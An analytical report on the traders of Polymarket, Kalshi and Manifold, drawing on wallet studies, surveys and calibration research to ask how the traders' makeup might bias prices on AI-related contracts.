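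Every trade on the international site leaves an entry on Polygon, a public blockchain. *Polymarket Users* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) turned the entries from November 2022 to March 2026 into a free dataset that gives the time, contract, price and quantity of each trade, and the wallets that posted and accepted the offer. Combined with the contracts' outcomes, these records show what each wallet has won or lost. Kalshi's trade records have no user identifier (*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, 2026), so an outsider can't tell whether a thousand trades came from one person or many. The same paper counted 2.39 million active wallets on Polymarket.

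The number of people is probably lower than the number of wallets, but nobody knows by how much, and some wallets may have several users. Some wallets can be traced to a common owner because the blockchain records which crypto account created them. According to the documentation for Allium's *user pnl by owner*, a commercial data table, this doesn't work for wallets opened through MagicLink, an email login service. Someone can also hide that they own several wallets by creating them from different crypto accounts.

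Some wallets may exist mainly to fake activity by trading with each other. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) excluded purchases by wallets that did most of their trading with a few partners, a possible sign of such activity. This rule excluded 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money, so fake activity probably inflates the number of users much more than the amount of money.

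The record contains no politics, sex or location, so a study of Polymarket has to infer what people are like from the trades themselves.

### Crypto money and American traders

The requirement to pay in cryptocurrency has probably shaped what people trade on the international site. Pew Research Center (2026) found that cryptocurrency contracts made up 20% of Polymarket's volume and 7% of Kalshi's, while political contracts made up 32% of Polymarket's and 4% of Kalshi's. These differences partly reflect what each site lists and promotes, so they aren't enough to show that the sites attract different people.

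Much of the crypto trading is very short term. Polymarket lists contracts on whether Bitcoin will go up or down over the next five minutes, fifteen minutes or four hours. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), trading in these and similar contracts on other coins grew from a few million dollars a day in October 2025 to between $30 million and $40 million by March 2026. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's figures, crypto accounts for 67% of purchases on the site but only 25% of the money, which works out at about $15 a purchase, against $92 in sport and $123 in politics.

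The ban on Americans has been less effective. Harry Crane, the statistician who co-wrote the Kalshi study, estimated that US users made about 30% of Polymarket's volume between May 2025 and April 2026, with a range from 19% to 48%. That range equals $10.6 billion to $26.7 billion, according to *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket’s Banned Offshore Platform* (2026). It is wide because the blockchain doesn't record nationality, so researchers have to infer it. Crane noted that many of the busiest markets were about American elections and sport, but foreigners bet on those too.

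Even at the top of the range, more than half of the money came from outside the United States. That weakens the complaint that Polymarket is a bad sample of American voters, since most of its volume probably comes from people who can't vote in American elections. But foreigners can still favour a candidate, and the estimate covers a later period than the 2024 campaign.

The Americans who remain are probably more unusual than those who traded in 2024, when Americans had few legal alternatives. Traders Union's *U.S. offshore prediction market activity reaches up to $34 billion, report says* cites the anonymity of crypto wallets as one reason blockchain sites dominate this offshore trading. Some Americans presumably also want contracts that the regulated exchanges don't list.

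### The typical account

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) gives the best description of ordinary users. It followed 11,989 accounts from 7 May to 19 June 2026. Pew chose ten busy events and took the accounts behind the latest 4,000 trades on each. The events, listed in Pew's *Appendix* (2026), included three sports matches, a ceasefire between the US and Iran, the price of Bitcoin, and which company would have the best AI model at the end of April.

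The median account made 46 trades over ten days, typically worth $6.50 each, and finished close to even. About a quarter of accounts made fewer than ten trades, while 11% made at least 1,000. Most people stuck to one subject, and trading habits differed by subject. The table covers accounts that made at least 75% of their trades on one topic.

| Main topic | Median trades in six weeks | Days with a trade | Typical trade |
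|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 69 | 12 | $9 |
| Crypto | 59 | 5 | under $4 |
| Politics | 13 | 7 | $6 |

Crypto traders make about a dozen small trades on each day they are active, while politics traders make about two. The sports figures may be higher than usual because the study period overlapped with the World Cup and the NBA and NHL finals.

The busiest accounts didn't do especially well. Those with at least 1,000 trades typically lost about $140, and 33% lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained that much. By contrast, only the most active group on Kalshi made money in 2024. The busy accounts in Pew's data also made trades of about $6, the same size as everyone else's, so the number of trades is a poor guide to whether a Polymarket account belongs to a professional.

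Pew's sampling method favours busy accounts. Someone who trades an event 200 times is much more likely to appear among its latest 4,000 trades than someone who trades it once, so the median user probably trades less than the study suggests. Several of the events had also finished by early May, so their last trades would have come when the outcome was almost certain. People who buy a contract at 99 cents may differ from those who bought it at 50.

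Pew published no separate figures for the accounts it found through the AI contract. Because the median trader makes about three-quarters of their trades on one topic, people who trade AI contracts could be quite different from the site's typical user.

### Who wins and who loses

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) calculated gains and losses on 588 million trades. The top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for someone to accept them, at prices that proved favorable once the outcome was known, while unsuccessful traders tended to accept other people's offers. In an earlier version of the paper, with data to October 2025, trading only by posting offers rather than only by accepting them was associated with a 36-percentage-point lower probability of losing money, according to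 Edelstein's news report *Study* (2026). The median user had never posted an offer.

Posting offers does not guarantee a profit. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), which shares three authors with the paper, explains that the biggest losers behave like market makers too. It also reports that about 40% of users had made money, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier version, where 70.8% had lost money. The later data and a different way of valuing open positions might explain some of the difference.

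Traders' results persist only modestly from month to month, and Akey and colleagues warn that even this may come from sample selection rather than skill. They are therefore cautious about concluding that a few well-informed people take money from everyone else and set accurate prices in the process.

Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), tried to separate skill from luck with a sign-randomisation test, which estimates how often a trader would have done as well if the direction of their trades had been random. TodayOnChain's summary of the results reported that the test classed only 12% of the top earners as skilled. Of all the accounts classed as skilled, 44% still qualified in a separate sample. So some traders probably do know more than the market, but a list of the largest winners is a bad way to find them.

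Trading, like profit, is concentrated. A Bloomberg analysis, reported in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, found that the roughly 5% of wallets that behaved like bots made 75% of the volume. But no small group of firms seems to control the big markets. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach examined 600 markets and found that the median had the equivalent of about 32 equally sized market makers. In some thin or niche markets, one to three wallets did most of the quoting. A small AI contract is more likely than a presidential election market to rely on so few wallets, so the views of one or two people could matter a lot.

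### Trump wallets and Harris wallets

*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026), the largest wallet study so far, also tries to take traders' politics into account. It uses 1.14 billion trade records from 3.1 million wallets, up to August 2026. The top 1% of wallets, about 31,000, supplied 79.2% of financial participation. This measure adds up everything a wallet buys and sells, so both rapid trading and large positions increase it.

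The researchers inferred traders' political orientation from purchases of Yes on Trump or Harris in September 2024, counting only purchases that accepted an existing offer. Of the 21,301 wallets that made such purchases, 9,361 bought only Trump, 7,474 bought only Harris and 4,466 bought both. They then compared the largest 5% of buyers, who had spent at least $2,788, with the smallest 5%, who had spent $1.09 or less. For each group, they recorded how October trading was divided among 22 subjects, excluding the presidential contract.

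The paper measures the difference between the Trump and Harris wallets with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two groups divide their trading identically and 1 if they have no subjects in common. By dollars, the divergence was 0.278 for small buyers and 0.073 for large ones, so the large Trump and Harris buyers spread their money over much the same subjects. The paper suggests that political preferences may lead to more differences in trading when less money is at stake.

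But this measure doesn't show whether the large traders agreed. Suppose two traders each put half their money on basketball and half on Bitcoin. One bets on the Warriors and a rising price, and the other bets on the Suns and a falling price. Their divergence is zero even though they disagree on both bets. The measure also doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show that either trader was well informed. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

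The statistical support is also weakest for the comparisons that weight wallets by money, which matter most for prices. The researchers randomly shuffled the Trump and Harris labels to see how often chance would produce a contrast between large and small buyers as big as the real one. Four of the six versions of the comparison passed this test, but the two that weighted wallets by money failed.

People who buy Trump are not necessarily Trump supporters, because many people buy a candidate when the price looks low. The cohort sizes suggest that this was common among large buyers. The top 5% should contain about 1,065 wallets, but only 334 of them had bought Harris alone and 251 Trump alone. The rest, nearly half, were probably two-sided traders who had bought both, versus 21% of all buyers. The comparison leaves them out. Among the large buyers who chose one candidate, more chose Harris, although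 this counts wallets and not dollars.

### Whether longshot buyers move prices

Gamblers have long tended to overpay for bets on unlikely winners, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. If small traders treat cheap contracts as lottery tickets, and nobody bets enough against them, Polymarket's prices for unlikely events will be too high. Small traders do seem to treat them this way. BeInCrypto quotes the Akey paper as finding that the bottom 95% of users made 56% of their trades below 10 cents or above 90 cents, compared with 28% for the top 0.1% of earners.

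Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested whether such contracts are mispriced. They calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it until the contract resolved, and averaged these returns in three ways.

| Method of averaging | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
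| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |

The longshot result changes sign because Polymarket groups related contracts into events. A question such as "Which company will have the best AI model?" has one contract for each company, most of them cheap. Longshots tend to do worse in events with many contracts. The first row counts each of these events many times, while the third counts it only once. The dollar-weighted loss is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%.

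In the tech category, which accounts for 1.1% of the money on the site, bets on longshots lost about 21% when contracts are weighted equally and 19% when they are weighted by dollars. Only the first figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. A 20% loss on a 5-cent contract means the contract was worth 4 cents, so its price overstated the probability by one percentage point. That error matters when judging whether a risk is 4% or 5%, but hardly matters for a forecast of 60%.

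It is harder to establish whether small traders cause the error. The 10% of accounts that had most favored longshots in the past made 26.6% of the next month's low-price purchases, but their returns were about the same as other longshot buyers'. The losses also appeared at every level of experience. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat these results as evidence against the idea that an especially loss-prone group of bettors explains the pattern. But longshot enthusiasts could still be pushing prices up, in which case everyone who buys at those prices pays too much, including experts.

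The loss on longshots may come partly from the cost of trading rather than from errors in the displayed probabilities. Dubach found that below 10 cents, the gap between the best buying and selling prices is 13% to 18% of the price. Someone who accepts an offer to sell therefore pays 6.5% to 9% more than the midpoint, about as much as the loss in the first row of the table. But traders who posted their own offers also lost money on longshots, so the gap can't explain the whole loss.

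Some buyers of cheap contracts may be well informed. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reported a 52% win rate for longshots in military markets, which it treats as a sign of insider trading. Trading on secret information would make prices more accurate, even if it is unethical.

### The $30 million position on Trump

In October 2024, one trader used several accounts to build a position on Trump that press reports put at more than $30 million. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, so building the same position there would have taken more than 35,000 people. The purchases were visible to anyone on the blockchain, but the trader's motive and the link between the accounts were not. Rajiv Sethi suggested to the Wall Street Journal that manipulation had probably skewed Polymarket's prices towards Trump. According to Crane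 and Strumpf, he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

A trader who only wants to make a profit can still move a price. Over the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's average price for Trump was 59.5%, which was 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's and one to two points higher than prices on the Betfair exchange and at British bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf mention the large position alongside this gap but don't estimate how much of the gap it explains.

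The price formula gives a sense of what it would take. Suppose that Polymarket's other traders, left to themselves, would have settled on Kalshi's 57.1%, and that the large trader thought Trump's chance was 80%. To lift the average to 59.5%, that trader would need a share s of the total weight such that

57.1 + s × (80 − 57.1) = 59.5,

which gives s of about 10%. At a belief of 90%, 7% would be enough.

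It is unclear whether $30 million amounted to that much. Traders exchanged about $3.6 billion on the contract, but that is gross volume, so it can't be compared with one person's position. At 60 cents each, $30 million buys 50 million contracts, and other people had to put up about $20 million to take the opposite side. They evidently did, but perhaps only at a higher price than they would otherwise have accepted.

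Kalshi's price is also a doubtful baseline, because traders there may have followed Polymarket's price. If they did, the gap between the two sites understates the effect of the large purchases. The gap could also have had causes unrelated to this trader. Other Polymarket users may have been more confident about Trump, and the gap could have persisted if moving money between crypto and dollars was slow or costly. Comparing the timing of each purchase with the gap would show whether it widened when the trader bought and closed when the buying stopped.

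A much smaller stake could have the same effect on an AI contract. In a $1 million market, one trader with a strong opinion could supply a tenth of the money with $100,000.

### Crypto users' expectations about AI

None of the wallet studies above measured what Polymarket's traders expect from AI. People who adopted cryptocurrency early might also expect other technologies to advance quickly. If so, their shared expectation would push up the price of any contract on rapid AI progress. This is plausible, but it relies on a stereotype that the studies didn't test.

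The trading data give some reason to be cautious about the stereotype. Much of the site's crypto activity consists of small, rapid bets on Bitcoin's price over the next few minutes, which require no opinion about technology. A person who holds crypto only because Polymarket requires it may have no interest in it. Even a good survey of crypto owners would not show which of them trade AI contracts or how much money they put in.

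For a better test, researchers could use the public records to sort wallets by how much of their trading is in crypto, then compare which side each group takes on the same AI contract on the same day. If the crypto-heavy wallets regularly bought the faster-progress side and lost money on it over many independent questions, that would be evidence of a shared prior. The test would miss any belief common to the whole site, since everyone there uses crypto to some extent. To detect such a belief, researchers would need to compare Polymarket's prices with those for identical contracts on Kalshi, where people can pay in dollars. Traders who buy on one site and sell on the other could still hide the difference by keeping the prices in line.

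## Sports bettors and professional traders on Kalshi since 2025

In October and November 2024, politics made up 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Pew Research Center. The records that Crane and Strumpf analysed therefore describe people who came to bet on an election. Most of Kalshi's trading is now on sport, and professional firms take the other side of many bets.

InGame, a gambling news site, found that sports made up only about a tenth of Kalshi's volume in the three weeks before 18 March 2025, the exchange's first full day of contracts on single games in the men's college basketball tournament. From then on, sports made up 75%, and they remained the largest category after the tournament ended.

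### From elections to football

Finance Magnates' *Kalshi's Youngest Traders Moved $5.4 Billion. Some Rivals Won't Take Their Money* put sports and parlays at roughly 80% of trading on Kalshi in August 2026, while Asterisk put sports at about 90% earlier in the year. A parlay is a bet that pays only if two or more things all happen. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, reported that parlays alone made up 61% of Kalshi's volume on the first full weekend of the American football season.

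Total trading volume has grown enormously. Business Today (2026) reported that more than $171 billion was traded on Kalshi between January and late August. In one week of late September, Kalshi handled nearly $16 billion in trades, or 80.5% of the volume across all prediction markets, according to *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (ReadWrite, 2026). By comparison, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) found that traders on the two sites put a combined $2.7 billion on the 2026 elections, down from $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

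These volume figures exaggerate the money at stake. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that customers traded a record $3.01 billion on Kalshi one Saturday in September, but 38% of that was long-shot parlays on which they staked only $4.1 million. The parlays therefore generated about $280 of volume for each dollar staked, which makes sense only if volume counts every contract at the $1 it might pay out.

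Kalshi says that users aged 18 to 21 account for 3.14% of volume. Fortune (2026) also cites a CNN estimate that this group traded $5.4 billion in the first eight months of 2026, $3.9 billion of it on sports. The two figures probably aren't independent, because 3.14% of $171 billion is $5.4 billion.

Kalshi gave the New York City Council more informative account data, and Gouker (2026) quotes the council's findings in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*. The city had about 484,000 individual accounts on 1 November 2026, and 10.5% of them belonged to people aged 18 to 20. This group did about 4% of the trading but had 17% of individuals' losses. Its net losses since January averaged about $175 an account, against about $100 for older traders. Very young traders are therefore numerous but have little influence on prices.

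The share of users who are women may have doubled, from 13% to 26%, in the ten months or so to March 2026. These figures come second-hand from The Gentle Light, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting. They count users rather than money, and women supplied only 3% of the money in 2024.

Many people who trade on Kalshi may never have visited its site, because the brokerage app Robinhood offers Kalshi's contracts to its customers. Robinhood's incoming finance chief said in late 2025 that "a very large chunk" of Kalshi's volume came from Robinhood, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Nears $1.8 Billion Weekly Volume as Prediction Markets Top $2.3 Billion*. Those customers already had an account for trading other things, so they may differ from people who sought out a prediction market.

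### The professional firms

A market maker offers to buy and sell the same contract at slightly different prices. For example, a firm might bid 48 cents for Yes and offer it at 51. If one customer sells to the firm and another buys from it, the firm keeps 3 cents whichever team wins. It loses money when a customer learns of something first, such as an injury to the quarterback, and buys at 51 before the firm can change its price. Professional traders therefore spend heavily on data and speed. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one firm spent more than $200,000 a year on data feeds, AI coding agents and servers.

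Prediction markets also reward market makers for quoting prices. The Roosevelt Institute mentions "financial incentives" and near-anonymity, but doesn't give rates or say what a firm must do to qualify. Those details would help show whether Kalshi's market makers can profit without forecasting well, as Polymarket's can.

A few of the firms are known. Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* names Susquehanna International Group, a large trading company, among those that price parlays. When a customer puts together a parlay, Kalshi asks outside firms to quote a price, which the customer can accept or refuse but not counter. Kalshi also has a trading affiliate, Kalshi Trading. A commentary on Gambling and the Law defends it as an ordinary market maker that puts up money when nobody else will take the other side. But a user may sometimes be betting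 against a company related to the exchange, which is hard to reconcile with Mansour's insistence that there is no house.

The professionals seem to be good at market making. The American Prospect describes a study of Kalshi trades in which takers, who accept posted offers, lost an average of 1.12% per trade, and makers, who post them, gained the same. In Kalshi's early days, before institutional firms arrived, takers came out ahead. The firms probably set better prices than the amateurs who posted offers before them, but the takers also changed and may have become easier to beat.

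### How much ordinary users lose

The Roosevelt Institute estimated in July 2026 that ordinary users had lost $583.5 million on Kalshi between its launch in July 2021 and 15 May 2026. Its researchers, Brad Lipton and Toyosi Odusola, analysed more than 400 million trades, worth over $32 billion, and added up the gains and losses of takers. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the losses, or 64% (the article has "more than two-thirds"). Complex contracts, including most parlays, accounted for over $100 million more.

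The weak point in Lipton and Odusola's estimate is that it counts every taker as a retail trader, because the trade records don't identify anyone. Professionals also take offers when they spot a stale price, and amateurs can post offers and wait. Skilled takers' profits would hide some of the amateurs' losses, and the estimate would miss amateurs' losses on offers they posted, so it is best read as what takers lost to makers.

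New York's figures avoid this problem because they separate individual accounts from institutional ones. Individuals in the city lost $52.5 million in the first ten months of 2026. Institutions there won $340 million, according to a post that Gouker quotes. Most of the institutions' winnings must have come from people elsewhere.

The institute wants tighter regulation, and its series *The Hidden House* argues that the industry's growing partnerships will make this harder. It also says the deck is "systematically stacked" against everyday users, citing a study in which the median user lost 8% of their stakes on prediction markets and 5% at a sportsbook. The total loss in the series' own analysis is much lower, at about 1.8% of volume. Both figures can be true, because a few heavy traders with small percentage losses can dominate the total while the typical user loses a larger share.

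Kalshi has acknowledged having nearly three times as many losers as winners, according to Landymore's *An Analysis Just Found Something Extremely Unflattering About What Happens to Users*, which includes no reply from the company. Landymore also reports that when a different analysis used data from the startup Juice Reel to argue that users lose money faster than on gambling sites, Kalshi called it part of an "extortion plot".

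Repeating the Roosevelt calculation has become harder. Dune, the data company that published Kalshi's trades, closed its free tables on 15 May, two days after the news site Sportico used them to report $117 million in retail parlay losses. Dune denies that the two events were connected and now charges $40,000 for access. Kalshi still offers the raw data, but the files are too large for an ordinary computer.

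### What people tell pollsters

Surveys give a very different picture of who uses these sites. For *Who Reports Using Polymarket?*, Huang and Dahlke (2026) asked 1,000 US adults one question about Polymarket in May 2026. Overall, 15.7% claimed to use it at least a little (17.7% of men and 14.2% of women). The shares were similar among Republicans (18.0%) and Democrats (16.8%).

Taken literally, 15.7% of American adults is over 40 million people. The largest study of Polymarket wallets found 3.1 million worldwide. Wallet records omit customers of Polymarket's separate US exchange, but there are unlikely to be tens of millions of them.

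The sex ratio is just as hard to believe. The survey implies that about 55% of Polymarket users are men, compared with 86% of Kalshi users in 2024. No feature of Polymarket would obviously explain such a large difference, though Kalshi may have attracted more women since then. Sampling error can't explain the whole difference either. Even if men's rate of use were 8 percentage points higher than women's, which is near the top of the plausible range, only about 63% of users would be men.

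Careless answers could explain both oddities. Four of the question's five answers counted as use, so if one respondent in ten picked at random, that would add about 8 points to the total, equally for men and women. Only 49.0% of claimed users answered a basic civics question correctly, compared with 82.5% of everyone else. A gap that large would be expected if many claimed users weren't reading the questions, although real users might simply know less about civics, since claimed use was also higher among people with less education.

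The sample is also too small to support detailed findings. It included 129 people who claimed to use Polymarket: 49 Democrats, 53 Republicans and 27 independents. A comparison of Republican and Democratic users relies on about a hundred people, some of whom may never have used the site.

Paradigm (2026) reported that 36% of voters use prediction markets and argued that the number "should change the entire regulatory conversation". Business Today notes that Paradigm is a major investor in Kalshi. The figure comes from a February 2026 Echelon Insights poll of 1,008 likely voters, and it includes the 19% who said they browse the odds without betting. Another 11% said they bet and 6% said they do both, so 17% bet on at least one site.

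This poll was more careful in some ways, since Echelon checked respondents against voter records and removed people who rushed or failed attention checks. It also found a bigger difference between the sexes, with 46% of men and 31% of women using the markets in some way. But the respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample. Only 11% of them called themselves very familiar with prediction markets, so at least a third of those who said they had bet did not call themselves very familiar. And in New York City, where Kalshi has long been popular, its 484,000 accounts equal about 7% of adults. Counting Robinhood customers and users of other sites would raise that figure, though perhaps not to 17%.

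Even a perfect survey would count people, when what matters for prices is how much money each of them trades.

### Whether prices differ by subject

If different people trade different subjects, prices might be better in some than in others. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject, Le fitted

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price.

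When a is 0 and b is 1, events priced at 70 cents happen 70% of the time. If b is above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The table gives b for Kalshi prices at different times before a contract closed.

| Subject | 1 to 2 days | 2 days to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
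| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices are unusually far off. With b at 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closes has about an 83% chance of paying. Sports prices are close to right in the last week before closing but less accurate earlier. Politics was also the outlier on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45, compared with 1.06 for sports.

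The time left before an event seems to matter at least as much as who is trading. In Le's data, sports prices more than a month before the event are as far off as political ones, although sports bettors presumably trade both the early and the late contracts. Few people want to tie up money for months to correct a small error. Who trades may also matter, because sport attracts professionals with statistical models, while politics attracts loyal supporters of both parties, who would pull a price towards the middle if they bought their own side at any price. Le's data don't identify traders, so they can't show this directly.

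Le also found that b in Kalshi's political markets rose from 1.19 for trades of a single contract to 1.74 for trades of more than 100, with no such pattern in sports. The political pattern wasn't reliable on Polymarket. The Kalshi result is only weak evidence against the idea that big money corrects political prices, because 101 contracts at 60 cents cost about $61, so the "large" group includes plenty of ordinary bettors.

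Political contracts also provide fewer independent tests than the number of trades suggests. The strongest effect was in contracts on the Electoral College, many of which presumably depended on the results of the same election night in 2024. When Le accounted for related contracts settling together, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold and roughly half of the variation in b was noise, but the political result held.

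None of Le's six subjects is AI or technology. If AI contracts resembled the average subject more than a month before closing (b = 1.32), a 20-cent price would mean about a 14% chance. That is a guess from other subjects. It concerns how far prices sit from 50%, not whether traders expect AI to advance too fast or too slowly.

### Whether sports bettors trade AI contracts

Kalshi doesn't release data on individual users, as Pew Research Center notes, so outsiders can't see how many of its sports bettors also trade AI contracts. Indirect evidence suggests that few do. Asterisk tracked the markets it judged potentially useful, including those on AI, across both real-money sites. Their monthly volume peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and has since fallen to about $466 million, while sports betting multiplied. If sports bettors often traded on other subjects, these markets should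 have grown too. On Polymarket, where the records are public, the typical trader also sticks mostly to one topic.

But AI trading is so small that a few sports bettors would be enough to change it. Asterisk counted only $25 million of volume in AI contracts on the two sites combined, less than 1% of what Kalshi traded on its record Saturday. Kalshi's sports volume in the first eight months of 2026 was about $137 billion. If bettors had moved one dollar in every 5,000 of that into AI contracts, they would have matched the entire AI total. Parlays inflate the sports figure, but even with a tenth of that volume, bettors would have needed to move only one dollar in 500.

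Some AI contracts might well appeal to sports bettors. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts pay according to a ranking on Arena, a site where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. They settle every week and resemble bets on a league table, which are familiar to people who bet on football. In Asterisk's view, these contracts are useless for real decisions, and the sites list them for bettors' benefit.

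People who work in technology are the other obvious candidates, and some may know the outcome in advance. The Roosevelt Institute mentions a Google employee who was charged after allegedly making a $1.2 million profit on Polymarket by using internal data to bet on the company's list of the year's top searches.

Kalshi's overall demographics are therefore very weak evidence about its AI prices. For example, the share of accounts belonging to people under 21 (10.5%) mostly describes people who bet on games, and the traders of AI contracts could be far older or far younger.

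A recent court order could provide a test of whether sports contracts lead young people to trade AI contracts. On 2 December 2026, a New York judge barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts to under-21s in the state while a lawsuit proceeds (Hughes 2026, *Judge orders Kalshi to stop allowing under-21 New Yorkers from sports bets*). They can still trade everything else. If sports contracts do lead young people to AI contracts, under-21s in New York should start trading fewer AI contracts than under-21s in other states. Kalshi already has the ages and addresses needed to check this.

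## Manifold's rationalist and technology users

Most of the money on Kalshi goes to sport, and very little goes to AI. Manifold's users write their own questions, and their interests look very different. Expertium (2026), in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, downloaded the site's resolved yes-or-no questions, dropped the shortest-lived and least traded, and counted the rest by topic. The count included 4,215 questions about AI, 3,412 about sport, 6,082 about New Year's resolutions for 2024, and 2,279 tagged with an online community around the streamer Destiny.

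One keen user can write hundreds of questions, so these counts don't measure how many people care about each subject. But they fit a site whose early users came largely from the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities.

### The communities Manifold grew out of

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a group blog about how to think more clearly. Rationalists tend to state beliefs as percentages, revise them in public and bet on their disagreements, so prediction markets appeal to them even when no money is at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, and the site's members were debating this long before ChatGPT. Many effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of their time or money. Plenty of people are both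 rationalists and effective altruists.

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. They wanted to let anyone write a question, open trading on it and decide the answer. An employee later recalled that nearly everyone who heard the idea thought it was crazy, including partners at the startup investor Y Combinator. The exception was Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a favourite blog among rationalists. Alexander gave the founders a grant and sent readers to their prototype, and many rationalists joined at about the same time.

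Manifold also received money from funders in similar circles, including $1.5 million from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the crypto exchange FTX, and over $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Since 2023, Manifold has held an annual conference called Manifest in Berkeley, California, where many rationalists live.

People connected with Manifold also deliberately recruited from these groups. Evaluators on Manifund, a charitable funding site that grew out of Manifold, assessed a project to win new users through a community space. One evaluator, Tod Waddington, praised its "very high-quality users" and thought a space to convert more effective altruists and rationalists was worth paying for.

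### What people get out of mana

A new account comes with 1,000 mana, and users who lose it lose no real money. Trading on Manifold mostly takes time, so the people who stay like the subject, the other users or the game.

Some Manifold users greatly enjoy trading as a game. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reports that in June 2025 users built structured loans out of mana and roughly reproduced the 2008 financial crash. It began when somebody noticed that prices on Manifold rarely get close to 100%, even when the outcome is nearly certain. None of this was necessary for forecasting. One of the site's most heavily traded questions was about how much trading it would itself attract. It drew 13.9 million mana from 51 traders, more than the 11.6 million that 3,770 traders put into a question on whether Trump would win in 2024.

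For mana's first few years, users could also convert it into charitable donations. A $500,000 grant from the Future Fund paid for the programme at first. In a comment on *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Chen mentioned taking a $100,000 salary in mana. The donation option meant that an effective altruist could treat good forecasting as a way of giving, which would have meant little to someone who came to gamble.

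People who prefer play money can still be good forecasters. Marcus Abramovitch, then Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, had also made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. But *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes a comment in which Abramovitch compared forecasting to the card game Magic: The Gathering, as something effective altruists enjoy that has some relation to useful things.

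### A survey of about 150 users

The most detailed account of Manifold users' beliefs comes from a user who blogs as Plasma Bloggin. *Survey Results Pt. 4* covers the philosophical questions in a long survey of these users, and each question drew around 150 answers.

One question was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that divides philosophers. A machine that has never been wrong predicts whether you will take one box or two. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the machine predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Some philosophers would take both because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking the open box as well always adds $1,000. Others would take only the closed box because people who do so leave with $1 million. If the machine is right with probability r, people who take only the closed box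 receive r × $1,000,000 on average, while people who take both receive (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the closed box has the higher average whenever r is above 50.05%.

Of the Manifold users, 129 chose one box in Newcomb's problem, 13 chose both and 11 were undecided, so 91% of those with an opinion chose one box. Among professional philosophers, slightly more choose both boxes than one. LessWrong's members have long favoured one box, so the result suggests strong rationalist influence.

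Other answers also suggest that respondents had rationalist and technological leanings. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results and underlies much of effective altruism, was the only moral theory that a majority endorsed. When asked what happens after death, 108 people answered "nothing", nine expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them, and eight expected heaven or hell.

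None of this directly affects the price of an AI contract. The more relevant question was about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. About 120 people gave their opinions in their own words. One would be surprised if AI hadn't killed everybody by 2035. Another expected no rogue superhuman intelligence in the next 100 years, and a third person had converted to Christianity to oppose unaligned AI. Ten respondents gave probabilities of extinction or a similar catastrophe, ranging from 2% to 90%. The median was between 25% and 30%, though the respondents didn't all mean the same catastrophe or deadline.

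Such a wide spread is evidence that Manifold's users don't all think alike about AI. They may still share a prior, because their views could vary widely around an average that is far from where other well-informed people would put it. The survey question also asked about danger rather than speed, so someone who expects harmless AGI within five years would report little concern but still buy contracts on fast progress.

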